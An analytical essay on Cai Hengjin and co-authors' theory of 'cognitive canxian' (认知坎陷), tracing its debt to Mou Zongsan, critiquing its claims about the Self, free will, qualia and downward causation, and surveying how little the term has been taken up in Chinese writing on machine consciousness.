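# 认知坎陷 (cognitive canxian): Cai Hengjin's co-authors and the spread of the term

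## What does 认知坎陷 mean, and where does the word come from?

认知坎陷 (renzhi kanxian, or "cognitive canxian" in its authors' English) is the central term in a theory of consciousness and intelligence that the Chinese computer scientist Cai Hengjin has developed with several co-authors. A cognitive canxian is a stable unit, such as "bottle" or "flight", that a mind makes by grouping physical processes that are similar but not identical. In the theory, consciousness consists of a great many such units, and intelligence is the ability to use them.

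Cai Hengjin is a professor at Wuhan University's School of Computer Science, where he works on management science and software engineering. He has a doctorate in space physics from the University of Alaska Fairbanks and is deputy director of the Mind Computing Committee of the Chinese Association for Artificial Intelligence. These details come from *Cai and Cai's Canxian*, a summary of the theory on the website of Closer to Truth, an American television series about science and philosophy. Cai Hengjin and his co-author Cai Tianqi verified the text on 12 September 2025, so it is fair to treat it as their own position.

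### Mou Zongsan's 良知坎陷

坎 means a pit, and 陷 means to sink or fall into one. An ancient commentary in the *Yijing* (Book of Changes) glosses 坎 as 陷. The philosophical term 坎陷 comes from Mou Zongsan (1909–1995), a New Confucian. His late books won him wide acclaim as the greatest Chinese philosopher of the twentieth century, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modern Confucianism* (2023). Mou and the thinkers around him sharply distinguished moral knowledge, which people find in themselves, from knowledge of the world, which they gather by seeing and hearing. Mou used 坎陷 to explain how a moral mind comes to know the world.

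Kant taught that people know things only as they appear, through space, time and categories such as cause and effect. He thought only God could have "intellectual intuition", a direct grasp of things as they are. Mou thought this was Kant's greatest mistake. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mou Zongsan (Mou Tsung-san) (1909—1995)* gives an example from Mencius, in which someone sees a child about to fall into a well and feels alarm at once. For Mou, that alarm is already intellectual intuition. One Confucian name for this intuition is 良知 (liangzhi), innate moral knowing, and it does not split the world into a knower and a thing known.

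This creates a difficulty, because science needs that split. Counting, measuring and tracing causes all require treating things as separate from one another and from the person studying them. Mou therefore argues that the mind restricts itself by submitting to forms and categories, a step he calls 自我坎陷 (ziwo kanxian, "self-negation"). In this restricted state it is a "cognitive mind" that encounters discrete objects with positions, numerical identity and causes. In the phrase 良知坎陷, liangzhi is what sinks, and it does so for the sake of knowledge. Nie Keji (2025), in *The “Presentation” and “Self-Negation” of Liangzhi*, describes a "heavenly mind" that negates itself for this purpose.

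Kanxian has no settled English translation. Gabriella Stanchina (2025), in *Self-limitation of the Moral Self as Kenosis*, prefers "self-limitation" and connects kanxian with sinking and descending. Stanchina treats the descent as a detour and stresses that the mind can return from it. Kenosis, in the title, is the theological idea of a higher being that gives up some of its fullness to act on a lower plane.

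Scholars still disagree about how to read the term 坎陷. In *再议“坎陷”* (2023), a reply to criticism from Lu Xuekun of Hong Kong's New Asia Institute, 杨泽波 (Yang Zebo) distinguishes two uses of it. The first concerns what Mou called "outer kingship", meaning government, prosperity and technical know-how, and the second concerns being. Cai Hengjin's borrowing is much closer to the second.

At least one of Mou's ideas clearly survives in 认知坎陷. Both Mou and Cai Hengjin hold that there are no separate objects until the mind acts. By acting, the mind loses something (directness for Mou, detail for Cai Hengjin) but gains objects it can handle.

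Almost everything else differs from Mou. Mou starts from an infinite moral mind and goes down to objects, while Cai Hengjin and Cai Tianqi start from physics and build up to mind. Mou holds that all reality is mind, whereas they hold that only physical processes exist at bottom. Mou accepted Kant's system as a good analysis of finite human experience, but they argue against Kant that every cognitive structure, including causality, formed over the long and accidental history of life. Their definition also leaves out morality. The grammar differs too, because Mou's 坎陷 is something the mind does, while the two authors also use canxian for the result and so can speak of countless canxians. The Closer to Truth text mentions Mou only in a closing note on the word, and the philosophers in its body are Descartes, Hume, Kant, Husserl and Dennett. It seems safer to say that the two authors took a word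 and an image from Mou than that they extended his philosophy.

### How a canxian forms

The authors define a canxian as a cognitive subject's "creative, non-linear editing" of four-dimensional spacetime. One of their examples, "bottle", makes this dense phrase easier to understand.

Physical events form a continuous run through three dimensions of space and one of time, and each event acts only on its immediate neighbours. On a kitchen table, some glass is holding some water, light is bouncing off it, and a few molecules are drifting away from the rim. A year later, in a shop across town, a differently shaped piece of plastic is holding oil. In the authors' view, nothing in the physics marks off either patch as an object or connects the two.

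A subject who has handled both then treats them as the same sort of thing, ignoring the material, the contents and the date. The authors call this joining of distinct processes "conflation", and they mean the word approvingly. "Non-linear" presumably means something like what it means in film editing, since the mind joins pieces that are not next to each other in space or time. The authors also call consciousness "non-local" in this sense, which has nothing to do with quantum physics.

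The result is a unit that the person can use again. A thirsty hiker who is handed an unfamiliar flask recognizes it as a bottle and so knows that it will hold water and pour, without having to work this out from the chemistry of its walls.

The last requirement is what the authors call transferability. Other people must be able to understand and use a canxian before it can become part of public knowledge. For example, when one person asks for the bottle, a listener who grew up with entirely different bottles passes the right thing. Once a canxian is public knowledge, it may outlast the physical matter it began with. The authors' example is a historical site, whose cultural meaning can be more durable and influential than its stones.

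They also liken the grouping to Husserl's epoché, a loose comparison at best. In the epoché, a philosopher suspends belief in the world's existence to study how the world appears. The grouping they describe is closer to what Husserl called constitution, the way consciousness forms one lasting object out of many shifting appearances.

### The Self and causation re-engineering

A grouping needs somebody to do it, so the authors have to explain where the first subject came from. They argue that the most primitive canxian is the Self, and that it began with life. A single-celled organism has a membrane that separates "me" inside from "not me" outside, and this boundary is a physical fact. The authors offer it as a physical basis for Descartes's "I think, therefore I am", because it means an "I" of a sort existed long before any thinking. They also use it to distinguish their view from theories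 that take a subject for granted or treat it as a functional illusion. *The Beginning and Evolution of Consciousness* (Cai Hengjin, Cai Tianqi and colleagues, 2016) gave an earlier version, which placed the division into Self and Outside World much later in evolution, in the sensitive touch of *Homo sapiens*.

The membrane neatly stops the regress, but it fits the definition poorly. If a canxian is the work of a cognitive subject, no subject existed to make the first one. If a membrane alone is enough for a Self, it is hard to explain why an oil droplet doesn't have one. One possible reply is that a living cell, unlike a droplet, actively maintains its boundary and treats its inside differently from its outside. That sounds right, though it makes the cell's activity matter more than its membrane.

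Another difficulty is that the physical world is supposed to contain no discrete objects until a mind makes them, yet the membrane has to be a real boundary before there is any mind. Perhaps a boundary can exist as a steep change in chemistry without counting as an object, but that claim would need an argument.

They define intelligence as causation re-engineering, the ability to discover canxians, work on them and use them to build new causal pathways. An organism can't follow every physical cause, so it substitutes a "psychological causality" that it arranges around goals. Their other example is "flight". A person who has grouped gulls, bats and beetles under one idea can ask how to get a human being to do the same, and that question leads to decades of work with gliders and wind tunnels. The air and the metal still obey physics, but the goal of human flight is now part of the causal chain.

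The authors think this deals with Hume's problem of induction. Hume pointed out that people see one event follow another but never see the "necessary connexion" between them. The authors say organisms create that connection psychologically, because it guides action and helps them survive. Hume would have agreed with much of this, since he traced the idea of necessity to a habit of the mind. But the problem of induction is about what justifies expecting the future to resemble the past. The fact that a habit has helped organisms survive so far can't justify this, because relying on that fact already assumes that the future will resemble the past.

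The theory also requires canxians to have real effects, which the authors call downward causation. They argue that a rule of chopstick etiquette constrains how the muscles of the hand move, so a cultural unit acts on a physical one. The philosopher Jaegwon Kim's standard objection to such views applies fully here. If every movement of the hand already has a sufficient physical cause, the etiquette adds no further cause unless it is itself one of those physical causes, in which case it is no longer a separate level. The authors want both a world made only of physical processes and a higher level with its own causal power, but the chopstick example doesn't show how they can have both.

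Cai Hengjin has also used the same vocabulary of consciousness to discuss AI policy. In an undated interview with the cryptocurrency outlet Coinlive, he called for stricter standards and proposed governing AI at three levels: as a tool, as the avatar of a person who is responsible for it, and in a metaverse that extends human consciousness and where superintelligence would take shape.

### Is a canxian more than a concept?

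Apart from its language of spacetime, the account of "bottle" describes grouping different instances under one reusable idea, which is roughly what philosophers and psychologists mean by having a concept. Transferability does not distinguish a canxian from a concept either, because most accounts of concepts already require that different people can share them. The authors themselves switch between the two words, and write of a "concept" that somebody "canxianizes".

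"Canxian" is a broader term than "concept". The Self of a single cell counts as a canxian, but hardly anyone would say that a bacterium has a concept of itself. This example is difficult to reconcile with transferability, since it is hard to see what other mind could understand or use a bacterium's Self. The authors describe transfer as a feature of a "viable" canxian, which may leave room for private ones. If so, a canxian must be transferable to succeed, but not to count as a canxian.

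The other difference is metaphysical. A concept is usually thought to sort things that already exist, but the authors hold that there was no bottle, only a continuous run of events, until somebody grouped them. This is a substantial claim of a kind philosophers have long disputed, but it does not help distinguish a canxian from a concept. Someone who accepts it can say that concepts divide up the world, without using the new word. The definition lacks an example from ordinary human thought of a concept that is not a canxian, or a canxian that is not a concept.

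### The English names

The authors say that they first called 认知坎陷 "cognitive attractor" in English, and that "cognitive canxian" came later. An attractor is a term from the mathematics of systems that change over time. It is a state, or a set of states, that a system approaches from many different starting points and returns to after a small push, like a marble settling at the bottom of a bowl. For example, in the equation dx/dt = x − x³, the quantity x can stand still at −1, 0 or 1. If x starts above zero, it moves towards 1, and if it starts below zero, it moves towards −1. So 1 and −1 are attractors, but 0 is not, because even a tiny push makes x move away from it.

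The attractor picture suits a canxian in that many different beginnings end in the same place, much as many different objects end up as "bottle". The bowl also resembles the pit in 坎. But an attractor is already in the equations, and the marble rolls into it whether or not anybody is thinking, which fits badly with a creative act by a subject. Neuroscientists also already use "attractor" for stable patterns of activity in networks of neurons. Attractors are different from the saddle points on which Cai Hengjin and colleagues based their case for free will. A saddle point draws a system in along some directions and pushes it away along others, so a tiny difference decides where the system goes next.

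"Cognitive crevasse" is another English rendering. Its origin is unclear, and the authors leave it out of their history of the name. A crevasse is a deep crack in a glacier, so the word keeps the sense of falling in. But it also suggests an accident and a gap, which is close to the abyss that Stanchina warns against in reading Mou. "Conscience Trap", the English given for 良知坎陷 in the Closer to Truth note, has the same fault.

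"Canxian" avoids the problem by leaving the term untranslated, since an unfamiliar word doesn't give readers a wrong picture. The authors devised the spelling themselves and give the pronunciation as "can-shian". Standard pinyin is kanxian, and anyone used to pinyin will read the authors' c as "ts". The drawback is that the spelling obscures the link to Mou. Scholars who write about Mou in English use kanxian, so a reader who searches for one spelling can easily miss work that uses the other.

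## Who wrote with Cai Hengjin, and what did they argue?

A search for either spelling could also miss *The Beginning and Evolution of Consciousness*, a four-page paper that Cai Hengjin and three co-authors published in November 2016 in the proceedings of a conference on AI and industrial engineering. Neither "canxian" nor "attractor" appears in its title, abstract or keywords. Its keywords include free will and the "hard problem", the question of why physical processes come with any experience at all.

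The three co-authors were Cai Tianqi, Zhang Wenwei and Wang Kai (the last two appear in print as Wenwei Zhang and Kai Wang). Only Cai Tianqi also wrote the 2025 preprints with Cai Hengjin. According to her Closer to Truth profile, she is on the faculty of the School of Innovation at the Hubei Institute of Fine Arts and holds a postdoctoral fellowship at Tsinghua Shenzhen International Graduate School. She has a master's degree in software engineering from the University of Wisconsin-La Crosse and a doctorate in management science and engineering from Wuhan University. Her research covers natural language processing, blockchain (a shared digital ledger that is very hard to alter) and conscious AI systems that would use blockchain.

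Cai Tianqi has a doctorate in Cai Hengjin's field from his university. The profile doesn't include its date or her supervisor's name, so it's unclear whether she was a student in 2016. There is also no mention of a family tie between them in the profile. The publisher's page for the 2016 paper doesn't include a post or institution for Zhang Wenwei or Wang Kai. Cai Hengjin also writes alone, and the Berggruen Institute lists his chapter 成己而圣 ("Becoming Saintly") in a volume on AI and Chinese philosophy.

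### The skin brain hypothesis

The 2016 paper's skin brain hypothesis concerns the origin of the Self. Cai Hengjin and colleagues propose that *Homo sapiens* evolved an unusually sensitive sense of touch, and that this leads each person to divide the universe into Self and Outside World.

Touch is a reasonable place to look for the origin of self-awareness. Someone who presses a thumb against a table feels one contact, but someone who presses it against their other palm feels one in the thumb and another in the palm. Touch therefore separates the body from everything else in a way that sight does not, since a hand looks much like any other object. Gallace (2012) suggests something similar about individual development in *Living with touch*, an article on the British Psychological Society's website. An embryo may begin to respond to touch just before the eighth week of gestation, while vision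 takes much longer to mature, and Gallace thinks awareness of oneself as separate from the world perhaps starts with touch.

This supports only part of the hypothesis. Touch also comes before sight in other mammals and in birds, so an early start can't be what set humans apart. Sensitivity alone can't explain the difference either, because the star-nosed mole finds its food with a snout that has far more nerve endings for its size than a human hand, yet moles probably don't have a sharper sense of Self than humans. The hypothesis needs to explain what human brains do with touch that mole brains don't.

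The keywords also include "the proto-consciousness", a term that usually means a primitive forerunner of full consciousness. Here it presumably refers to the bare division between Self and Outside World, before language or reflection.

By 2025 the authors had moved the first Self from human skin to the membrane of a single cell. On this view every living thing has a Self, so moles are no longer a difficulty, but touch loses its special role. The skin brain hypothesis might still explain how humans came to have a richer Self than other animals, though that is a much smaller claim than the one in the 2016 abstract.

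### Do saddle points leave room for free will?

Cai Hengjin and colleagues write that the universe follows physical equations but has many degrees of freedom and contains saddle points. They conclude that it can develop in different directions and that free will can influence which one it takes.

A horse's saddle curves up towards the horse's head and tail and down towards the rider's legs. A marble released at the front rolls towards the middle of the seat, then slips off to the left or right. The simplest equations for this are dx/dt = x and dy/dt = −y, where y is the distance along the horse's spine and x is the distance to the right of it. y shrinks towards zero while x moves away from it. If x starts at one millionth, it reaches 1 after about 14 units of time. If it starts at minus one millionth, it reaches −1 in the same time. So two marbles that start in almost the same place can end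 up on opposite sides of the horse. Nonlinear systems behave similarly close to a saddle point.

The idea that this might help with free will is old. In 1873 the physicist James Clerk Maxwell was interested in unstable situations, such as a rock balanced on a mountainside, where a tiny influence can have an enormous effect.

But under these equations, every starting value of x has exactly one future, and a marble that starts at exactly zero never falls to either side. The outcome is hard to predict because nobody can measure x precisely enough, but it is still determined. (Newton's equations do allow several futures from one start in peculiar cases, such as a ball on top of a dome of a particular shape that the philosopher John Norton described, but not at ordinary saddle points.) Having many "degrees of freedom" doesn't make a system undetermined either. In physics, the phrase means the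 number of independent quantities needed to describe a system, and a system with billions of them can be just as deterministic as a pendulum.

It is also unclear how a will would act at the saddle. If it comes from outside physics, it only has to move the marble by a millionth, but even that breaks the equations the universe supposedly follows. If the will is brain activity, it is already part of the starting conditions and the equations cover it. Compatibilists, who think free will and determinism can both be true, would accept this, because they think people act freely when their own reasons guide what they do. Saddle points would then help explain how a small event in the brain can turn into a large movement, but they wouldn't provide a second possible future.

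Quantum chance might make the future really open. The philosopher Robert Kane suggested that a finely balanced brain could magnify quantum events until they affect a difficult decision, and a saddle point would magnify them well. But the openness would come only from chance, and Kane had to work hard to show that such a decision still belongs to the person who makes it. The 2016 abstract doesn't mention quantum physics, so the saddle points are the only source of openness in its argument.

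According to the abstract, cognitive beings take an active part in how the physical world develops, and their intelligence is "entangled with subjective biases", whereas machines only carry out algorithms. Saddle points can't be the basis for this contrast, because computers contain many of them. A common type of memory cell stores a 0 or a 1 as one of two stable electrical states, with a saddle point between them. Engineers normally try to keep circuits away from it, but some use it to turn electrical noise into random numbers.

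The remark about bias is more promising. A hungry person sees a kitchen differently from someone who has just eaten, because food matters more to the hungry person. But machines have biases too, since a system that learns from data picks up the biases in that data. The difference between human and machine bias would therefore have to lie in what "subjective" means, which most needs explaining.

### Why does pain hurt?

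Cai Hengjin and Cai Tianqi returned to these questions in two preprints dated 2025 on PhilPapers, an online index and archive of philosophy: *The Origin, Evolution, and Future of Consciousness* and *Qualia as an Embodied Meaning Interface*. Closer to Truth draws on both in its summary of the theory. "Qualia" are the felt aspects of mental life. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Qualia* gives examples such as running one's fingers over sandpaper or smelling a skunk. Hardly anyone denies that qualia exist in this broad sense, but philosophers disagree about how they relate to the physical world.

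The authors start from a problem of coordination. As bodies grew more complex, they evolved specialized systems, such as the nervous, immune and hormonal systems, but the whole animal still had to act as one. The authors think this required an urgent signal that carried little information, and that qualia evolved to provide it.

When a cook grabs a very hot pan, cells in the palm break open and leak chemicals, nerve fibres fire at different rates, blood vessels widen and immune cells begin to gather. A full description would take millions of numbers, and the cook needs almost none of them. Pain reduces all of this to something like a place, an intensity and an urge to let go. The authors shorten this to "pain = avoidance needed". They call such a signal a "meaning condensate" and say it is transferable, which here seems to mean that different systems within one body can use it.

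They also connect the idea to predictive coding, a theory in which the brain constantly predicts its inputs and mainly passes on the prediction errors. If the brain expects the palm to be 33 °C and it is 60 °C, the error is 27 degrees. They describe a quale as the "texture" of such an error as it spreads through the whole system, and they say its "affective weight" makes the body respond.

Pain is useful. People born unable to feel it often injure themselves badly without noticing. It is less clear that the body's systems need pain to work together. A patient under general anaesthetic feels nothing, but surgery still triggers inflammation and a rise in stress hormones, so those systems can respond together without any felt signal. Pain seems to matter more for what a person does next, such as protecting a burnt hand and being careful with the pan the next day. The claim would lose little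 if it were limited to coordinating that kind of behaviour.

Even then, the hard problem remains. The fire alarm panel in a large hotel turns readings from hundreds of smoke and heat detectors into one urgent signal that sends everybody to the exits, and presumably it feels nothing. If a signal can compress information and coordinate a response without anyone feeling it, those functions don't explain why pain hurts.

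The paper attributes differences in how people feel pain to each body's own history. It describes a quale as a unique "dynamic resonance mode", which arises when an input to a particular body interacts with that body's entire history. On this account, if one person had years of painful dental work as a child and another has never needed a filling, the same needle feels different to them because it sets off very different networks of meaning.

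This is a decent explanation of why pains differ, but the objection was about why there is any feeling at all. Things that presumably have no experience also have individual histories. Two phones that have learned from different owners' messages will finish the same sentence differently, and nobody takes this as evidence that phones feel anything.

Perhaps the authors mean something stronger, that the resonance is the feeling, as water is H₂O, so it would be a mistake to ask how one produces the other. Philosophers call this an identity theory, and it has serious defenders. But the points about compression and personal history don't favour it, because a dualist, who thinks that mind and matter are fundamentally different, could accept them all. An identity theory also fits awkwardly with the authors' description of their theory as non-reductive.

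The authors describe the resonance as "non-replicable", which creates another problem. The philosopher Donald Davidson imagined lightning striking a swamp and creating, by chance, an exact physical copy of him. Suppose the cook were copied in the same way. The copy would have a brain identical to the cook's but none of the cook's past. If it feels the burn exactly as the cook does, the feeling depends on the body's present structure rather than its past, and can in principle be copied. If it feels something different, or nothing, it still drops the pan at the same moment, because its nerves and muscles are the same. The difference in feeling would then have no effect on behaviour, but the authors insist that qualia do have effects.

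### Can chopstick etiquette move a hand?

Cai Hengjin and Cai Tianqi are not alone in wanting something like downward causation. *Causal-Pattern Theories of Consciousness* gives two reasons for wanting conscious processes to have effects. One is that there is some evidence of such effects in people and some animals. The other is that a theory should arguably be able to explain how consciousness evolved from a world that had none. The second reason matters a great deal to the two authors, since they claim that qualia evolved because they were useful. (A useless trait can evolve alongside a useful one, as the red colour of blood came with haemoglobin, but the authors reject this picture of consciousness.)

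The main obstacle is still Kim's objection, which rests on the principle that Smith, Smith and Stocks call causal closure in *Mind, Mechanism, and Materialism*.

In China it is bad manners to stand chopsticks upright in a bowl of rice, because they look like incense for the dead. A child does it, a grandmother objects, and the child's brain changes slightly. Twenty years later, the grown child lays the chopsticks flat without thinking. Sound waves, synapses and muscle fibres account for every step, and the etiquette itself never pushes on a muscle.

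But the etiquette still seems to matter. The exact neurons involved differ from person to person, but all these people share the rule. Their hands would have moved differently under a different rule, but probably not if only a few neurons had been different. The philosopher Stephen Yablo defended mental causation in roughly this way, using the example of a pigeon that pecks at anything red. When it pecks at a scarlet triangle, "because it was red" is a better explanation than "because it was scarlet", since the pigeon would have pecked at any other shade of red too. Similarly, the rule may explain the hand's movement better than the neurons do.

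This is probably the best version of downward causation available to the authors. It lets a rule count as a cause without adding a new force to physics, so it fits their view that only physical processes exist at bottom. But it falls short of the "distinct, causally potent level of reality" they claim, because someone who agrees with Kim can reply that a better explanation isn't an additional cause. It also applies well beyond minds. A thermostat's setting explains why the heating came on better than a list of its atoms would, but this doesn't show that the thermostat is conscious.

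### Could a machine be conscious?

In 2016 machines appeared in the argument as a contrast. By 2025 Cai Tianqi's research interests included conscious AI systems, and Cai Hengjin had arranged his work under the headings Life (biological evolution), Life+ (human civilization) and Life++ (human-machine symbiosis), according to Closer to Truth. This is a clear change of direction, though symbiosis doesn't require conscious machines, since the humans could be the only conscious part. The summary of the theory leaves open whether an artificial system could be conscious by itself.

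The theory makes it easier to call a machine intelligent, since causation re-engineering doesn't require cells or skin. It is harder to call one conscious, because the authors say that the Self began with living cells and that qualia depend on the history of a body. A warehouse robot could meet much of this description. It has a casing that separates inside from outside, and it could have damage sensors that feed a single urgent signal and years of wear and learning that no other robot shares. To exclude the robot, they need to explain what being alive adds, but if they include it, they have to explain why the hotel's alarm panel doesn't also qualify.

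A chatbot with no body fits less well, because engineers can copy it and everything it has stored onto a second computer, so its history is hardly "non-replicable". Blockchain may be meant to help here, since a ledger that nobody can rewrite could give an artificial agent a single past that others can check. That is only a guess, because Cai Tianqi's profile mentions conscious AI and blockchain together without explaining the connection. A ledger might show which of two copies came first, but it is hard to see how it would make either of them feel anything.

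## Who else has used the term?

There is no confirmed case of anyone outside Cai Hengjin's group using 认知坎陷 in an argument of their own. General web searches found only one page that prints the Chinese term, the Closer to Truth entry on the theory. Those searches didn't cover databases of Chinese journals and theses such as CNKI, so citations and independent use may well exist there.

### How old is the term?

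The only firm date for 认知坎陷 in print is 12 September 2025, when Cai Hengjin and Cai Tianqi verified the text of that entry. The term is probably older, because according to the closing note its English name used to be "cognitive attractor". But the note doesn't date either name, and the abstract of the 2016 conference paper uses neither.

Cai Hengjin's Chinese journal articles are the obvious place to look for an earlier use. Four titles are worth checking, though his authorship and the journals are unconfirmed:

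- 触觉大脑假说、原意识和认知膜 ("The skin brain hypothesis, proto-consciousness and the cognitive membrane")
- 认知坎陷作为无执的存有论 ("Cognitive canxian as an ontology without attachment")
- 行为主义、联结主义和符号主义的贯通 ("Connecting behaviourism, connectionism and symbolism")
- 超级智能不可承受之重——暗无限及其风险规避 ("The unbearable weight of superintelligence: dark infinity and how to avoid its risks")

The article on "ontology without attachment" (无执的存有论) would matter most, partly because 认知坎陷 is in its title. Ontology without attachment is Mou Zongsan's name for an account of things as they are in themselves. In his system, kanxian leads to the opposite, an "attached" ontology of separate objects. An article that equated kanxian with ontology without attachment would engage with Mou much more closely than the Closer to Truth note does, and perhaps disagree with him.

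The term is also likely to appear in theses from Wuhan University. These would need careful sorting, because a student's use of a supervisor's term is weaker evidence of its spread than a stranger's, even if the student and supervisor have never published together.

### The Closer to Truth entry

The entry does show that the theory is visible outside China. Closer to Truth lists the theory in its online catalogue of theories of consciousness under non-reductive physicalism, the view that everything is physical but that minds can't be fully explained in lower-level physical terms. Robert Lawrence Kuhn, who created and hosts the series, began the catalogue to collect and categorize theories rather than judge them, so inclusion is not an endorsement.

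The entry isn't independent use either. The two authors approved its text, which is based on their own two preprints. The other three works in its reference list are by Hume, Kant and Dennett. The entry would count as independent use if somebody at Closer to Truth had used canxians to explain something that the authors had not.

### Four Chinese works on machine consciousness

A sample of four Chinese works on machine consciousness gives a rough check on whether people working on similar questions mention the theory. Neither 认知坎陷 nor Cai Hengjin's name turned up in any of them, but the absence is much more informative for some works than for others.

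*Theory of Cognitive Relativity* (Li Yujian, 2024), published in the *Journal of Electronics & Information Technology*, is the best test of the term's spread. Li, who works at Guilin University of Electronic Technology, argues that consciousness rather than capability makes AI "strong". Neither the term nor Cai Hengjin appears in the paper's abstract or its 113 references. Their absence is informative because the references are broad, covering Chinese research on machine consciousness, a "living mirror" theory that ties consciousness to living things, and even an article on self-consciousness from Baidu Baike, a Chinese online encyclopedia.

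Li's questions are also close to Cai Hengjin's. One of Li's main claims is that a system's capacity for consciousness can't exceed its capacity for sensation. The skin brain hypothesis also links the mind to the senses, but Li's principle only sets an upper limit, so an animal with very rich senses could still have little consciousness. The star-nosed mole is therefore less of a problem for Li than for the skin brain hypothesis.

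In another of Li's examples, two robot astronauts think and communicate directly in radio signals, without decoding them into human speech. This would be a good case for discussing transferability, such as what the robots must already have in common for one to use the other's signal about a dangerous kind of rock it has learned to recognize. Li instead works within his own framework of "cognitive relativity", which goes back to at least 2005.

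*The Philosophical Reflections on the Latest Developments of Machine Consciousness* (You Jun and Zhou Changle, 2018) is a much weaker test. You and Zhou submitted their review in March 2017, only four months after the 2016 conference paper came out. Almost all of their 47 references are to foreign work, some of it in Chinese translation, so the absence of Cai, a Chinese computer scientist, is hardly surprising. They do list the Buddhist philosophers Xuanzang and Kuiji alongside modern theorists of consciousness, so they aren't closed to Chinese thought.

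Their own proposal partly resembles the canxian theory. They think that an explanation that goes directly from a physical state to a conscious one will always leave a gap, so they put an "awareness structure" between the two. Neurons or a computer could build this structure, which would then generate experience. Cai Hengjin and Cai Tianqi likewise put a network of meanings between a burnt hand and the pain, and both proposals still face the hard problem of consciousness.

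Lin Zuoquan wrote *人工意识* ("Artificial Consciousness", 2025) for a general audience at Peking University. The first draft is dated 10 September 2025, two days before the Closer to Truth entry was verified. Lin counts more than twenty scientific theories of consciousness but describes only two in any detail.

Lin's essay is still useful as an example of an author taking up somebody else's term. Lin borrows 次意识 ("para-consciousness") from a recent article, which a footnote credits only as a private communication. Lin then uses the term to hypothesize that machines might develop their own form of consciousness, with functions like those of human consciousness but without subjective experience. Lin also suggests that engineers could develop this in stages, like the levels of automation in self-driving cars. If an author with no connection to Cai Hengjin did the same with 认知坎陷, that would be independent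 use.

The most recent of the four is a policy report from ShanghaiTech University, *人工智能意识前沿* ("Frontiers of AI Consciousness", 2026). It came out nine months after the authors verified the entry, so timing doesn't explain the omission. But the report deals mostly with Western laboratories, researchers and laws. Its section on biology features Borjan Milinkovic and Jaan Aru, who argue that consciousness depends on the physical processes of living bodies, including metabolism. Cai Hengjin and Cai Tianqi's claim that the Self began with living cells would have fitted well there.

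These four works can't represent Chinese writing on consciousness as a whole. The sample also includes no specialist work on Mou Zongsan or New Confucianism, and readers of such work would recognize 坎陷 at once.

### Why might uptake be low?

If a proper database search also finds little, there are several possible reasons. All are inferences, since none of the four works discusses the theory or gives a reason for omitting it.

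The changing English names probably make the theory harder to follow in English. They matter much less in Chinese, where an author can simply use 认知坎陷. The word itself may be the difficulty there, because a philosopher who knows Mou will expect an argument about moral knowledge, and an engineer may not know the word at all.

The subject is also scattered across disciplines. The four works come from an electronics journal, a philosophy of science journal, a mathematics department's website and a policy series, and someone could read one of these regularly without coming across the others. The authors also tend to use their own vocabulary, as Li does with "cognitive relativity", and the term's overlap with "concept" gives them little reason to adopt it.

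Low uptake may also be fairly common in this field. The journal's page for Li's paper shows 2,210 views and no citations, although such counters often miss citations.

I think the lack of anything to build or measure matters more than the name.

 

You and Zhou report that engineers complain that most theories of consciousness offer metaphors rather than models a computer could run. They say an engineer would need a formal description of consciousness, an algorithm that computes it, and a manageable amount of computation. "Creative, non-linear editing" of spacetime is not yet a formal description.

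Other theories have come closer. ShanghaiTech's report describes a framework by Patrick Butlin and colleagues, who turned several theories into 14 features that researchers can look for in an AI system. For global workspace theory, researchers can check a system's design for features such as a workspace of limited capacity and a mechanism that broadcasts the workspace's contents to all the other modules.

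A similar feature is hard to find for canxians. One possible test is whether a system can group different inputs into a unit that another system can use. An image classifier that labels flasks and jars "bottle" and sends the label to a warehouse robot would already pass, but few people would call it conscious. A test based on a body's "non-replicable" history would be too strict, since it would exclude any program that engineers can copy, whatever that program could do.
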